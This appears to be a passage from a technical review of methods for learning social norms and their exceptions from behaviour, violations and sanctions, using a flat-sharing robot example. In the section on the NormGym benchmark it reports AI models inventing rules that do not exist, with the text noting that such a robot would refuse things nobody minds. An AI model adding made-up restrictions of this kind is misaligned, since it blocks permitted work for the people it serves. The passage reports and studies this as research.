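Suppose Jonas has made 100 ordinary trips to the balcony without entering Mira's bedroom. Then the smoke alarm goes off, and he runs through her bedroom to reach the fire escape on the balcony.

Under a bedroom ban, that run has a probability of zero. The formula multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrations, so the whole record also has a probability of zero, no matter how many obedient trips it contains. The learner therefore has to drop the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and hope later work will relax this requirement.

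One remedy is to replace the ban with a penalty. If Jonas enters with probability q on any trip, the chance that he stays out on 100 trips and enters on one is $q(1-q)^{100}$, which is highest when q = 1/101, or odds of 1 to 100. Without a penalty, the odds that he enters are about 2 to 1. A penalty of w multiplies them by $e^{-w}$, so a penalty equal to about 5.3 steps lowers them to 1 to 100. The robot keeps a soft rule against entering, but it expects Jonas to enter on about 1% of trips whether or not there is an alarm.

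The other remedy is to let the ban depend on context. The table compares the three models, assuming that Jonas's penalty for taking a step is the same during an alarm as on any other day. The last column gives the probability of the whole record of entries under each model.

| What the robot believes | Enters on an ordinary trip | Enters during an alarm | Chance of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without exceptions | 0% | 0% | 0% |
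| One penalty for entering | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Ban that lifts during an alarm | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The ban with an exception fits about 180 times better than the best single penalty. Even a robot that initially assigned 1% probability to the exception and 99% to the penalty would now assign 65% to the exception. Most of this evidence comes from the 100 obedient trips, because they make the one entry so hard to explain as a whim.

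But the robot can only find this exception if it considers "alarm" as a feature. If Jonas wore slippers only on the day of the alarm, a ban that lifts when he wears slippers would fit just as well. To tell which exception is right, the robot would need to see more alarms or have a prior belief that slippers are irrelevant.

### Turning the ban into a penalty

Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, wanted to handle cases such as drivers who break the speed limit in an emergency. Their method, MESC-IRL, learns soft constraints as a penalty for each place, action or other feature, which it subtracts from the known reward for the task.

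The method finds the penalties by repeatedly comparing how often its current model predicts a feature with how often the feature appears in the demonstrations. If the model predicts that Jonas will be in the bedroom on 67% of trips but he is there on only 1%, the method raises the bedroom penalty. It stops adjusting when the two frequencies match, which for Jonas's record happens at the penalty of 5.3 steps.

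Some uses call for a verdict on whether something is forbidden, so Glazier and colleagues also convert each penalty p into a probability:

$$P(\text{constrained}) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{p-\sigma}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here σ measures the typical spread of the rewards, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A penalty of σ gives 50%, and a penalty of 3σ gives 88%. Even a penalty of zero gives 27%, so these figures are better for ranking suspected constraints than for judging how sure the robot should be.

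In the tests, each straight step carried a penalty of 4 points and each violation a penalty of 50, so a detour of up to 12 steps lost fewer points than breaking a rule. When the true constraints were hard, MESC-IRL inferred fewer constraints that didn't exist than Scobee and Sastry's method did with few demonstrations, and did about as well with many. It also recovered soft constraints in grids where one move in ten went wrong, and its errors fell sharply as the number of demonstrations rose towards 100.

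Glazier and colleagues then had to decide how an agent should weigh its goal against the constraints. They tried a weighted average of two policies, one that ignores the constraints and one that respects them. They also tried a psychological model of choice in which attention switches between the goal and the constraints while preferences build up. Across 100 random grids, the attention model reached the goal in fewer steps and broke fewer constraints than the weighted average.

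The experimenters generated the demonstrations by computer and left experiments with human decision makers for later, so the claim that the trade-offs are human-like depends on the psychological model. The agent also didn't learn when to change the weights. The experimenters moved them step by step from "constraints only" to "goal only" and recorded the results. In Mira's flat, the override condition would be that an alarm should shift the weights, and a robot trained this way wouldn't learn it.

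### Breaking one norm to keep another

The alarm may also trigger a second norm, such as "leave the flat quickly if there is a fire". Jonas then breaks one norm to keep another, and the robot can learn which matters more to him. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, developed a method for this in which the robot gets a list of possible norms and learns a weight for each from behaviour.

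They write the norms in *linear temporal logic*, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The bedroom rule would be "always not in the bedroom". To measure how badly someone breaks a norm, they count the moments that one would have to cut from the record for the rest to comply, with later moments counting for less. The total cost of a course of action is

$$\text{Viol} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{Viol}_i$$

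where $w_i$ is the weight of norm i. The learner looks for weights under which the cheapest behaviour resembles what it saw.

Suppose the bedroom route to the fire escape takes four steps, two of them inside the room, and the corridor route takes five. Ignoring the discount for later moments, the penalty for the bedroom route is four times the weight of the fire norm plus twice the weight of the bedroom norm, and the penalty for the corridor route is five times the weight of the fire norm. The bedroom route therefore has the lower penalty whenever the fire norm has more than twice the weight of the bedroom norm. On ordinary days the fire norm adds no penalty, so Jonas stays out of the bedroom. The weights give the right prediction in both contexts without an explicit exception to the bedroom norm.

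Jonas's run doesn't show whether the fire norm has three times the weight or thirty. Kasenberg and Scheutz's experiment had the same limit. In a 3-by-3 grid, an agent had two norms, to be in a "good" cell and to avoid a "bad" one that lay directly in its way. They gave the learner ten short episodes of behaviour and four candidate norms, two of them decoys. The table gives the weight on avoiding the bad cell divided by the weight on being in the good one.

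| What the demonstrator did | True ratio | Learned ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight through the bad cell | 1 | 0.5 |
| Went through the centre | 3 | 2.1 |
| Went round the far side | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| Gave up on the good cell | 15.7 | No weight on the good cell |

For the first three demonstrators, the learned weights reproduced the behaviour exactly. For the last, the learner put some weight on a decoy norm against entering the good cell and got several moves wrong. The first ratio was off by half because any ratio below about 1.8 leads to the same route. The method's running time grows exponentially with the number of norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz say makes it impractical on real systems.

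Temporal logic does have an advantage for permissions that last. If Mira says "you can take my dishes" on Monday and "leave them for now" on Thursday, the right act on Friday depends on what she said last, which the robot can't see by looking at her desk. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) simulated a similar case, in which a robot should give care only while a patient's most recent signal is consent. Ordinary IRL, with a reward that depends only on the current situation, chose the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps in all 500 trials.

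Adding the patient's current wishes to the description of the situation would fix this, but the designer would have to know in advance that consent matters, which is close to already knowing the norm. A temporal-logic learner could in principle discover the rule, although Kasenberg and colleagues expected theirs to take a long time to find such a complex rule.

### Letting the context choose the norm

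Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents*, make context part of what the robot learns. Their example is a privacy norm that matters when a domestic robot enters a bathroom but not when it enters a kitchen. The method, CNIRL, learns one reward function for each norm and an *activation function* that scores how much each norm matters in a given situation. The robot then acts on a combined reward:

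$$R(s,c) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \varphi_k(s,c)\,R_k(s)$$

Here, s is the state of the task, such as where the robot is, and c is the context, such as whether an alarm is sounding. $R_0$ is the reward for the task, and each other $R_k$ is the reward for a norm. The scores $\varphi_k$ add up to 1. The learner adjusts the rewards and scores together to make the demonstrated actions as likely as possible. From Jonas's trips, it could learn to give the bedroom norm a high score on ordinary days and a low one during an alarm.

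Keeping context separate from the task also saves a lot of computation. A learner that adds the context to the state has to calculate how every combination of state and context might lead to every other, while CNIRL solves a smaller problem once for each norm. With ten yes/no facts about the context, there are 1,024 possible contexts, and with five norms CNIRL reduces the computation per round by a factor of about 200,000.

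The saving depends on the assumption that the robot's actions don't change the context. This holds for an alarm but not for a dirty mug, which the robot can wash. Once the mug is clean, the exception no longer applies, but a planner that treats dirtiness as fixed could keep moving the mug when it should leave it alone.

Guo and colleagues tested CNIRL on a simulated waiter in a 15-by-15 room. The waiter had to reach the kitchen, and on the way it had to serve the nearest guest who wanted something and keep clear of guests who didn't. They report that CNIRL solved the task even though the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with the number of guests.

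The activation function doesn't distinguish an exception from a norm that never applied. The privacy norm doesn't cover the kitchen, while an alarm overrides the norm where it does apply, yet both cases get a low score. The robot behaves the same way in both. The difference would matter afterwards, for example if Jonas ought to tell Mira that he had been in her room.

### Learning rules that people can read

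A score from a learned function is hard for Mira to check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) instead extracts a short logic program from people's recorded behaviour. The method alternates between inverse reinforcement learning, which identifies behaviour that people avoid, and *inductive logic programming* (ILP), a form of rule induction. It learned compact sets of rules for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and a traffic simulator. A second agent that started with these rules trained faster, and the rules kept it from breaking any norms while it explored.

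Deane and Ray (2025), in *Symplex*, point out that existing methods of this kind learn only hard constraints, which can't change when new demonstrations conflict with them. Their own system, Symplex, is meant to keep learning when that happens. It works in a loop:

1. A neural network learns by trial and error how to reach the goal, using a method called deep Q-learning.
2. Symplex looks for an action that the network now considers best but the experts never take. This becomes a *seed constraint*.
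3. An ILP program called ACUITY turns the accumulated seeds into general rules about which actions are invalid.
4. Symplex subtracts a penalty from the network's reward for every invalid action, with larger penalties for newer rules. The network then trains again.

Deane and Ray tested Symplex in SUMO, a traffic simulator. It learned two rules, which in plain words are:

- an action is invalid if it would take the car off the road
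- an action is invalid if it would take the car into a junction while the light is red

Symplex then received new demonstrations on a larger map, where a pothole blocked the road. An agent with hard constraints was stuck because it could neither drive through the pothole nor leave the road. Symplex didn't have to start learning from scratch. It added a third rule that, at the spot just before the pothole, every action is invalid except moving in one particular direction. This rule makes sense only if that direction leads around the pothole. Breaking it carries a larger penalty than breaking the rule against leaving the road, so the car leaves the road, passes the pothole and comes back.

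*Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Deane and Ray, 2025) gives a longer account and calls the general approach NSICRL. In the traffic simulator, NSICRL learned hard constraints more efficiently and accurately than existing methods. It also kept working when new expert behaviour revealed exceptions to earlier rules. Deane's doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic learning of constrained behavioural policies through environmental exploration and expert interaction* (December 2025), adds a Pacman game in which Symplex complied with norms about as well as earlier systems with hand-written rules.

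### An exception or a cheaper violation?

In the pothole case, Symplex does what a driver who knew the exception would do. But Deane and Ray say that leaving the road still carries a penalty, so the car learns to violate the old constraint. A true exception would remove the penalty in that context, so the two would lead to different behavior if the sizes of the penalties changed.

Suppose the car loses 5 points for each move off the road and 20 for breaking the pothole rule. If going around the pothole takes two moves off the road, the penalty is 10, so the car goes around. If the pothole is wider and the detour takes five moves, the penalty is 25, so the car drives into the pothole. A driver with a true exception for potholes would go around in both cases. The car could also make the opposite error and leave the road with no pothole in sight, if cutting across the grass gained it more than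 5 points per move.

The order of learning matters too. If the car learned the pothole rule first and the road rule second, the road rule would carry the larger penalty, and the car could drive into the pothole. Similarly, suppose Mira lets the robot take her dirty mug on Monday and reminds it on Tuesday not to move her things. If the robot treats her reminder as a newer rule, the reminder overrides the exception, although she probably meant both to apply.

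The form of the third rule causes another problem. Symplex's rules define only which actions are invalid, so it made the detour possible by penalising everything else. That does no harm on a blocked road, where the car has to go round anyway. But Mira's "go ahead" only permitted the robot to take the mug. Encoding it the same way would turn that permission into a duty, because leaving the mug on the desk would become a violation.

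Other formalisms can represent permissions directly. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses defeasible deontic logic, a formal language for obligations and permissions in which a *strong permission* can act as an exception to a prohibition. Someone has to supply the permission to enter the bedroom during an alarm, but once supplied, it blocks the conclusion that entering is forbidden, so there is no violation to penalize, however long Jonas stays in the room.

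Symplex could learn a true exception with human help. ACUITY lets a user reject a proposed rule or point it towards other conditions. Deane and Ray suggest that a person could step in when the system first proposes "stay on the road" and steer it towards a version that mentions potholes. The exception would then be part of the rule and wouldn't depend on the size of any penalty. Without that help, Symplex overrides a rule by choosing the violation with the smaller penalty.

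### Newer methods still assume obedience

Research from 2026 has made constraint inference more accurate and less dependent on unsafe data, but the main assumption remains. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) considers people who want different things but live under the same rules. Its method, MOCI, groups demonstrations by preference and looks for constraints that explain what all the groups avoid. This could help with Jonas, who may avoid the living room because he dislikes the carpet. If another flatmate walks through the living room, it isn't forbidden.

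The simulated experts in the main experiment preferred either grass or rocks, and none could enter water. MOCI learned both preferences from 20 unlabelled routes and correctly inferred that water was forbidden, but it also classified some harmless tiles that no expert had visited as forbidden. Its mean squared error in recovering the constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods.

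Modelling two kinds of people doesn't seem to account for most of that improvement. In a separate test over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI's error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with one, a small difference compared with the variation between runs. MOCI is as strict about exceptions as its predecessors. It considers banning only places that no demonstrator has entered, so Jonas's run during the alarm would permanently rule out a ban on the bedroom. Shah and colleagues say their method can't handle rules that people occasionally break.

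*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that earlier methods often needed examples of forbidden behaviour or let the robot break rules while exploring. Its system first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the world. It then generates small changes to the expert's actions that would have earned more reward, and treats them as probably forbidden because the expert didn't choose them. In simulated control tasks, this recovered constraints better than existing methods that learn from fixed data, without any unsafe demonstrations.

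The method also uses a standard condition from optimisation. If c is a constraint that must stay at or below zero, and λ is the pressure it puts on the expert's choice, then

$$c \le 0,\qquad \lambda \ge 0,\qquad \lambda c = 0$$

A constraint can therefore affect behaviour only where the expert is at its boundary, as Jonas is when he walks past Mira's open door. This lets the learner learn a lot from a few good demonstrations. But Zhang, Chou and Chiu assume that every demonstration obeys the constraints, and their training penalises the learner for marking anything an expert did as forbidden. If the alarm isn't part of the recorded state, Jonas's run counts as evidence that anyone may enter the bedroom.

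### Rule, preference or urgency?

A more basic objection to all these methods is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, as with Jonas's table-clearing. Scobee and Sastry note that a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner could build constraints into the reward instead of keeping them separate. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, give a reason to keep them separate: constraints can produce behaviour that is hard to express with a reward alone.

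In a comparison of norms and rewards, Kasenberg and colleagues ran 50 trials in which simulated demonstrators had random rewards and no norms, then used their norm learner to infer norms from the behaviour. In many cases, an agent following the learned norms collected about as much reward as the demonstrator. Such norms are useful for imitation even though the demonstrator had none, so a well-fitting norm is weak evidence that a person has it.

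The alarm example has the same weakness. The comparison that favoured the exception by 180 to 1 assumed that Jonas has the same step penalty during a fire as when he is carrying laundry. If his step penalty were eight times as large when he is in a hurry, he would run through the bedroom with a probability of 94%, even with the entry penalty of 5.3. The record would then favour the exception by less than 3 to 1.

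Other situations would distinguish much better between the two explanations. In the table, "urgent" means that the penalty for each step is eight times as large, and "no quicker" means that Jonas has only two routes of equal length, one of which goes through the bedroom.

| Situation | Chance of entering if alarms are an exception | Chance of entering if urgency outweighs a penalty |
|---|---|---|
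| Ordinary trip | 0% | 1% |
| Alarm, bedroom is quickest | Almost 100% | 94% |
| Urgent errand, no alarm | 0% | 94% |
| Alarm, bedroom is no quicker | 50% | 0.5% |

The robot has seen only the first two rows, which are nearly the same under both explanations. The other two would show which explanation is right, but Jonas may never be in either situation while the robot is watching. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that a learner could make up new dilemmas and ask people about them. For example, the robot could ask Mira whether Jonas may cut through her room when he is late for a train.

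## What do observed violations, sanctions and blame reveal?

When Jonas takes something from Mira's desk, she either objects or lets it pass, and the robot can learn about her rule from either reaction, even if she doesn't mean to teach it. Constraint inference from expert demonstrations relies on the assumption that people keep the rules, so a single breach can make it drop a rule altogether. Researchers who study sanctions expect breaches and use people's reactions to interpret each one.

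### An actor and a judge

*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) models a scene with two people, an *actor* who keeps or breaks a possible norm and a *judge* who can object or stay silent on seeing a breach. Each also has personal desires. Jonas may like a clear desk, and Mira may simply want her mug back. But the norm, if it exists, affects both of them, so a learner can combine evidence from the two.

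Suppose the robot is 80% sure of Mira's rule. It expects Jonas to take a mug 10% of the time if the rule exists and 60% of the time if it doesn't. It expects Mira to object to half of all breaches if she has the rule, and to 5% of such acts if she doesn't, because she is sometimes just annoyed. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives:

| What the robot has seen | Belief in the rule |
|---|---|
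| Nothing yet | 80% |
| Jonas takes the mug | 40% |
| Jonas takes the mug and Mira objects | 87% |
| Jonas takes the mug and Mira says nothing | 26% |

To test whether people reason this way, Tan and Ong recruited 200 people in the United States online. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who is watching, can ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street in front of Darcy. Some participants judged how likely the norm was before anything happened, or how people would act with and without it. Tan and Ong used those answers to set up their models, then compared the models' predictions with the judgements of participants who had seen the breach. In both stories, belief in the norm fell after the breach and rose again after a reprimand.

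They tested three accounts of how people think norms work, and two simpler models that left out either norms or desires. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | How it works | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | The norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly | 0.944 | 0.934 |
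| Joint effect | The norm affects actions but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | The norm affects actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | There is no norm | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | There are no desires | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, mainly because participants' answers supported its separate parts. Participants thought a norm makes people want to comply, and that it makes compliance more likely even among people who want the same thing. The littering results also support the model, but in the tray results it did worse than its two rivals and no better than the model without norms. Many participants were also certain of the norm from the start, so the study could detect a drop in belief more easily than a rise.

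A robot using any of these models would have trouble with exceptions, because the models treat a norm as either existing or not. If Mira says nothing when Jonas takes her dirty mug, the robot's belief in the whole rule drops to 26%, and it might then take her sketchbook. The robot needs "the rule exists, but not for dirty dishes" as a separate hypothesis.

### Learning many norms at once

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built a learner that considers many possible norms. It operates in a Markov game, a simulation in which several agents act at each step and change a shared world. The agents collect apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier.

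An obligation in this world has a precondition (the norm's activation condition), a goal and a deadline. For example, if an agent is a cleaner and more than 30% of the river is dirty, it must clean the river within 20 steps. A prohibition specifies a type of action and a result that the action must not have, such as entering a patch of someone else's land that has apples on it.

To judge a candidate norm ν, the learner asks how likely other agents' actions would be if they accepted it. It calculates a value Q for each action a in state s, subtracting a penalty for breaking the norm, and assumes that

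$$\pi(a \mid s, \nu) \propto e^{Q^{\nu}(s,a)}$$

Suppose taking a mug is worth 1 point more to Jonas than leaving it, and breaking Mira's rule would lose him 3 points. He would then take the mug 73% of the time without the rule and 12% of the time with it. Seeing him take it therefore cuts the odds that the rule exists to about a sixth of what they were, while seeing him leave it raises them by a factor of 3.3. If he leaves the mug on two evenings and takes it on one, the odds end up higher than they started.

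The learner has 68 candidate norms, which can be combined in about 3 × 10²⁰ ways. It keeps one probability for each norm, rather than one for each combination, and updates each probability as if its norm were the only one. This shortcut is called a *mean-field approximation*.

After watching three experienced agents for 300 steps, the learner had picked up most of their five norms. Oldenburg and Tan compare this with the millions of steps that *model-free* methods need, which learn habits by trial and error without predicting how the world will change. But their learner already knew the list of candidate norms, could see everyone's actions and had a reasonably accurate model of the world. It also needed more computation for each decision.

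It learned too many norms as well. By the end it had found 83% of the real norms, but of all the norms it was at least 95% sure of, only 32% were real. Some of the false ones came from coincidence. The cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while more than 55% of the river was dirty, and it sometimes concluded that moving then was forbidden. It made the opposite mistake with a farmer's obligation to pay a cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand them over and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner was only 40% sure that the obligation existed.

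The shortcut also causes a problem for exceptions. A permission such as "Mira's dirty dishes may go to the sink" forbids nothing, so on its own it predicts the same behaviour as having no norms, and no observation would make it more likely. The learner could find the exception only as part of a complete rule, such as "do not move Mira's things unless they are dirty dishes".

Even that might not help if Jonas leaves two of Mira's clean things alone for every dirty dish he takes. With the figures above, each such round still raises the odds for the plain ban by a factor of about 1.7, because the two acts of restraint outweigh the breach. The odds for the rule with the exception rise even more, but the learner never compares the two rules directly. It would become nearly certain of both and obey both, and so leave the dishes where they are.

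A learner also needs a way to act on uncertain norms, and Oldenburg and Tan tried two. With *thresholding*, an agent obeys every norm whose probability is above a set level. With *sampling*, it draws a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, obeys those for a while and then draws again. A robot that was 80% sure of Mira's rule would ignore it under a 95% threshold, but with sampling it would obey the rule after about four out of five draws.

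Sampling norms lets agents explore, but it can interrupt longer tasks. In a simulation where new agents replaced old ones, a prohibition on eating too many apples persisted even when agents lived for only 50 steps, while obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. One likely reason is that agents drew new norms every ten steps and abandoned obligations they had already started to carry out.

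### How much is a reprimand worth?

Oldenburg and Tan's agents never punished each other. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* by Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, used both behaviour and sanctions to infer norms. Its learner watches agents move between the nodes of a network and considers rules such as "never visit this node" or "after this node, go to that one next". For each rule, it tracks the odds that the rule exists versus there being no norms at all.

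The learner allows for a breach that nobody sees, a breach that someone sees but ignores, and a punishment that has nothing to do with any norm. If someone breaks an existing norm, the chance of a visible sanction is

$$P(\text{sanction}) = p_{\text{pun}} + (1-p_{\text{pun}})\,p_{\text{obs}}\,p_{\text{sanc}}$$

Here $p_{\text{pun}}$ is the chance of punishment for some other reason, $p_{\text{obs}}$ the chance that someone notices the breach, and $p_{\text{sanc}}$ the chance that they then object. If the norm doesn't exist, the chance of punishment is just $p_{\text{pun}}$. Cranefield and colleagues set these to 1%, 99% and 99%, which describes a very strict society. Mira might notice half of Jonas's breaches and object to half of those. The table shows how each reaction would change the odds that a rule exists, leaving aside the evidence from the breach itself.

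| After an apparent breach | Strict society | Mira's flat |
|---|---|---|
| Someone objects | Multiplied by 98 | Multiplied by 26 |
| Nobody objects | Divided by 50 | Reduced by a quarter |

A reprimand is strong evidence in both places, but silence is much weaker evidence in Mira's flat. A robot that carried over the strict settings would abandon her rule after one or two breaches she didn't notice. The robot has to learn how often she objects to breaches before it can learn anything from her silence.

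The breach itself is also evidence, and so is compliance. Suppose Jonas would choose at random among his three routes to the balcony if nothing were forbidden, and the learner assumes that people comply 99% of the time. If the bedroom is banned, each trip along the corridor is about 1.5 times as likely as it would be without the ban, and a trip through the bedroom is 100 times less likely. Twelve trips along the corridor would offset the evidence from one through the bedroom.

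Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a network of 35 nodes, repeating each experiment 50 times. The learner adopted the 18 most likely norms without requiring certainty, although the scenario had only seven. In the table, precision is the share of its chosen plans that complied with the real norms, and recall is the share of compliant plans it would still use. Both are for 20 observations with visible sanctions.

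| How often others chose to ignore the norms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

Two older methods did far worse. One looked for whatever came before a sanction, and the other for whatever people avoided. After 20 observations, both had inferred so many bans that neither accepted more than about 5% of the compliant plans. The comparison somewhat favours the Bayesian learner, since Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test norms in its rule language. Even so, the learner's precision was about 65%, so roughly a third of its plans broke a norm.

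When people ignored the norms 30% of the time, visible sanctions helped the learner avoid forbidden plans but also made it avoid some harmless ones. Cranefield and colleagues suspect that the unrelated punishments, such as Mira snapping at Jonas for interrupting her, caused the second effect.

### When people withhold blame

Silence is hard to interpret because people have several reasons not to blame someone. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as the result of a series of questions. People ask whether something happened that violated a norm, whether a person caused it, and whether they did it intentionally. If it was intentional, people consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person should have and could have prevented it.

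Blame can stop at any of these questions, and the robot learns something different about the rule depending on which one. The clearest evidence is often what Jonas says in his defence.

| Jonas's answer to Mira | Type of defence | If true, what it means for her rule |
|---|---|---|
| "That one's mine" | The norm doesn't apply | Nothing changes |
| "I never touched it" | He didn't do it | Nothing changes |
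| "It was dirty, so I washed it" | Justification | There may be an exception for dirty dishes |
| "I thought it was mine" | Excuse | The rule stands |

In this account, a justification is an acceptable reason for something done on purpose, and an excuse points to a cause that the person couldn't have prevented. Jonas meant to take a mug, but not Mira's. If he had no way of knowing whose it was, she has little reason to blame him. If her name was on it, he should have looked. Either way, the act was wrong. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2018) treats wrongness and blame as separate judgements.

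Malle and colleagues also allow a false belief to justify an act, if the belief was sensible. Suppose Jonas hears the radiator dripping, thinks the ceiling is leaking, and moves Mira's sketchbook. Mira may well thank him. The robot should then learn that her things may be moved to save them from water, even though the sketchbook was in no danger this time. If it recorded only what was true that evening, it would learn the wrong exception, for instance that her sketchbook may be moved when the radiator drips.

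But Jonas's answer alone proves little, because people nearly always defend themselves. Malle and colleagues cite one study in which people contested 95% of the complaints made directly to them, and another in which denials and justifications made up 65% of spouses' replies. So the robot should also note whether Mira accepts the answer. If Jonas says "it was dirty" and Mira replies "Oh, fine, thanks", that supports an exception, while "I don't care, ask me first" means there isn't one.

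Mira may also blame Jonas and say nothing. Malle and colleagues separate the private judgement from the public act of blaming, which has its own norms about who may blame whom and for what. Brink and Nelkin (2024) point out that blaming someone can be wrong even when they deserve it, because it might do more harm than good or the critic might be guilty of the same thing. If Mira borrowed Jonas's charger without asking yesterday, she may say nothing about the mug. If a third flatmate also dislikes people touching other people's things, Mira and that flatmate may each wait for the other to say something.

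Spoken blame isn't perfectly reliable either. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a study of blame and robot errors, describes earlier work by Monroe and Malle in which people revised their blame when they got new evidence. Biases could appear when people felt less need to justify their judgement, such as when blaming members of another group. Mira's reprimand to a visitor may therefore be weaker evidence of a rule than the same reprimand to Jonas, whom she lives with.

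### Putting a number on silence

Suppose Jonas takes a dirty mug from Mira's desk, and she sees him and says nothing. Before her reaction, the robot thinks he is four times as likely to have broken her rule as to have used an exception for dirty dishes. If there is an exception, the robot expects her to stay silent 95% of the time. If he broke the rule, it expects silence half the time. The odds of an exception become

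$$\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{0.95}{0.5} = 0.475$$

which is a probability of 0.475 / 1.475, or about 0.32. Her silence has raised the robot's belief in the exception from 20% to 32%, so a violation is still about twice as likely. If she had objected, the belief would have dropped to about 2%. A reprimand changes the odds by a factor of ten here, and silence by a factor of less than two.

If Jonas keeps taking dirty dishes and Mira keeps saying nothing, the probability rises to 47% after the second evening, 63% after the third and 92% after the sixth. This assumes that each silence is separate evidence. If she keeps quiet every evening because she dislikes arguments, six silences provide little more evidence than one.

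The calculation also leaves out excuses. Suppose that, before Mira reacts, an honest mistake is as likely as an exception, and that she would let a mistake pass 90% of the time. After one silence, the probabilities are about 25% for an exception, 23% for an honest mistake and 52% for a plain violation. More silence will rule out a plain violation long before it distinguishes an exception from an honest mistake. To tell those two apart, the robot needs other evidence, such as seeing Jonas take the next dirty mug after Mira has told him whose it is.

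### Testing current models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested whether current AI models can learn norms from sanctions. In their benchmark, a newcomer enters a simulated café or shop with five to nine other agents and a hidden norm. The norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on customs it already knows. There are 50 of them, in four families:

- access, such as leaving only by the left door
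- procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns
- coordination, such as queueing in a zigzag
- allocation, such as letting only one agent at a time into a marked zone

The newcomer model has 200 steps to learn the norm while doing its own tasks. At least one of the other agents ignores the norm, so there are always violations to see, and a red X marks any agent that breaks it. After each step, the model writes down its current guess at the norm. Its last guess carries over to new test episodes, where the shortest route would break the norm. *Joint success* means finishing the task without any violations. The table gives results for the café where the models learned the norm.

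| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol can usually follow these norms once it knows them, so its main difficulty is working out what they are. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well in unfamiliar places, with 51.3%, so what it had learned wasn't tied to the café. People reached 88%, but that figure counts only the best performance on each of 25 norms. Li and colleagues used it to show that the tasks were solvable and don't report average human performance. The published results don't cover the newer models now available.

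The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others break the norm, and almost nothing from seeing others comply. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must stay more than six cells away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none of these moves got a red X. The model revised its conclusion only when it received a red X itself. Most human participants said they relied on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

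This is a bad sign for learning exceptions, which often depends on noticing that someone did a seemingly forbidden thing and nobody minded. That is easier to notice in NormGym than in a home, where Mira's silence is never as clear a sign that something is allowed. The benchmark marks every violation immediately, so a move without a red X is certainly allowed, and any one of those 173 moves alone should have refuted the model's rule.

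The models also invented rules. In Claude Opus 5's final answers, 43% of the rules had no basis in the real norm. In one case it correctly described how to queue, then added a compulsory exit route and forbidden areas. Oldenburg and Tan's learner also tended to invent rules, and a household robot that did this would refuse to do many things nobody minds.

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to judge whether other agents' moves broke a norm. Its accuracy rose from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success on unfamiliar norms stayed at zero. Training it to choose its own actions as well raised joint success to 13.7%, but the model still learned almost nothing from watching others.

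NormGym's norms never change during an episode, its sanctions are public, and scripts control the other agents. Some of its norms resemble bans with exceptions, such as one that forbids sitting down unless the agent has first visited a marked zone. But the newcomer learns each norm from scratch, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model that already knows a rule can add an exception to it.

### Habits that nobody enforces

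Silence means approval in NormGym, but it is the punishment in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026). There, a newcomer joins a group of language models that discuss difficult exam questions. If its message breaks a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", the others answer only "No response." and withhold their reasoning. Mira might likewise show her annoyance by not speaking to Jonas for the rest of the evening, and a robot could easily mistake her silence for consent.

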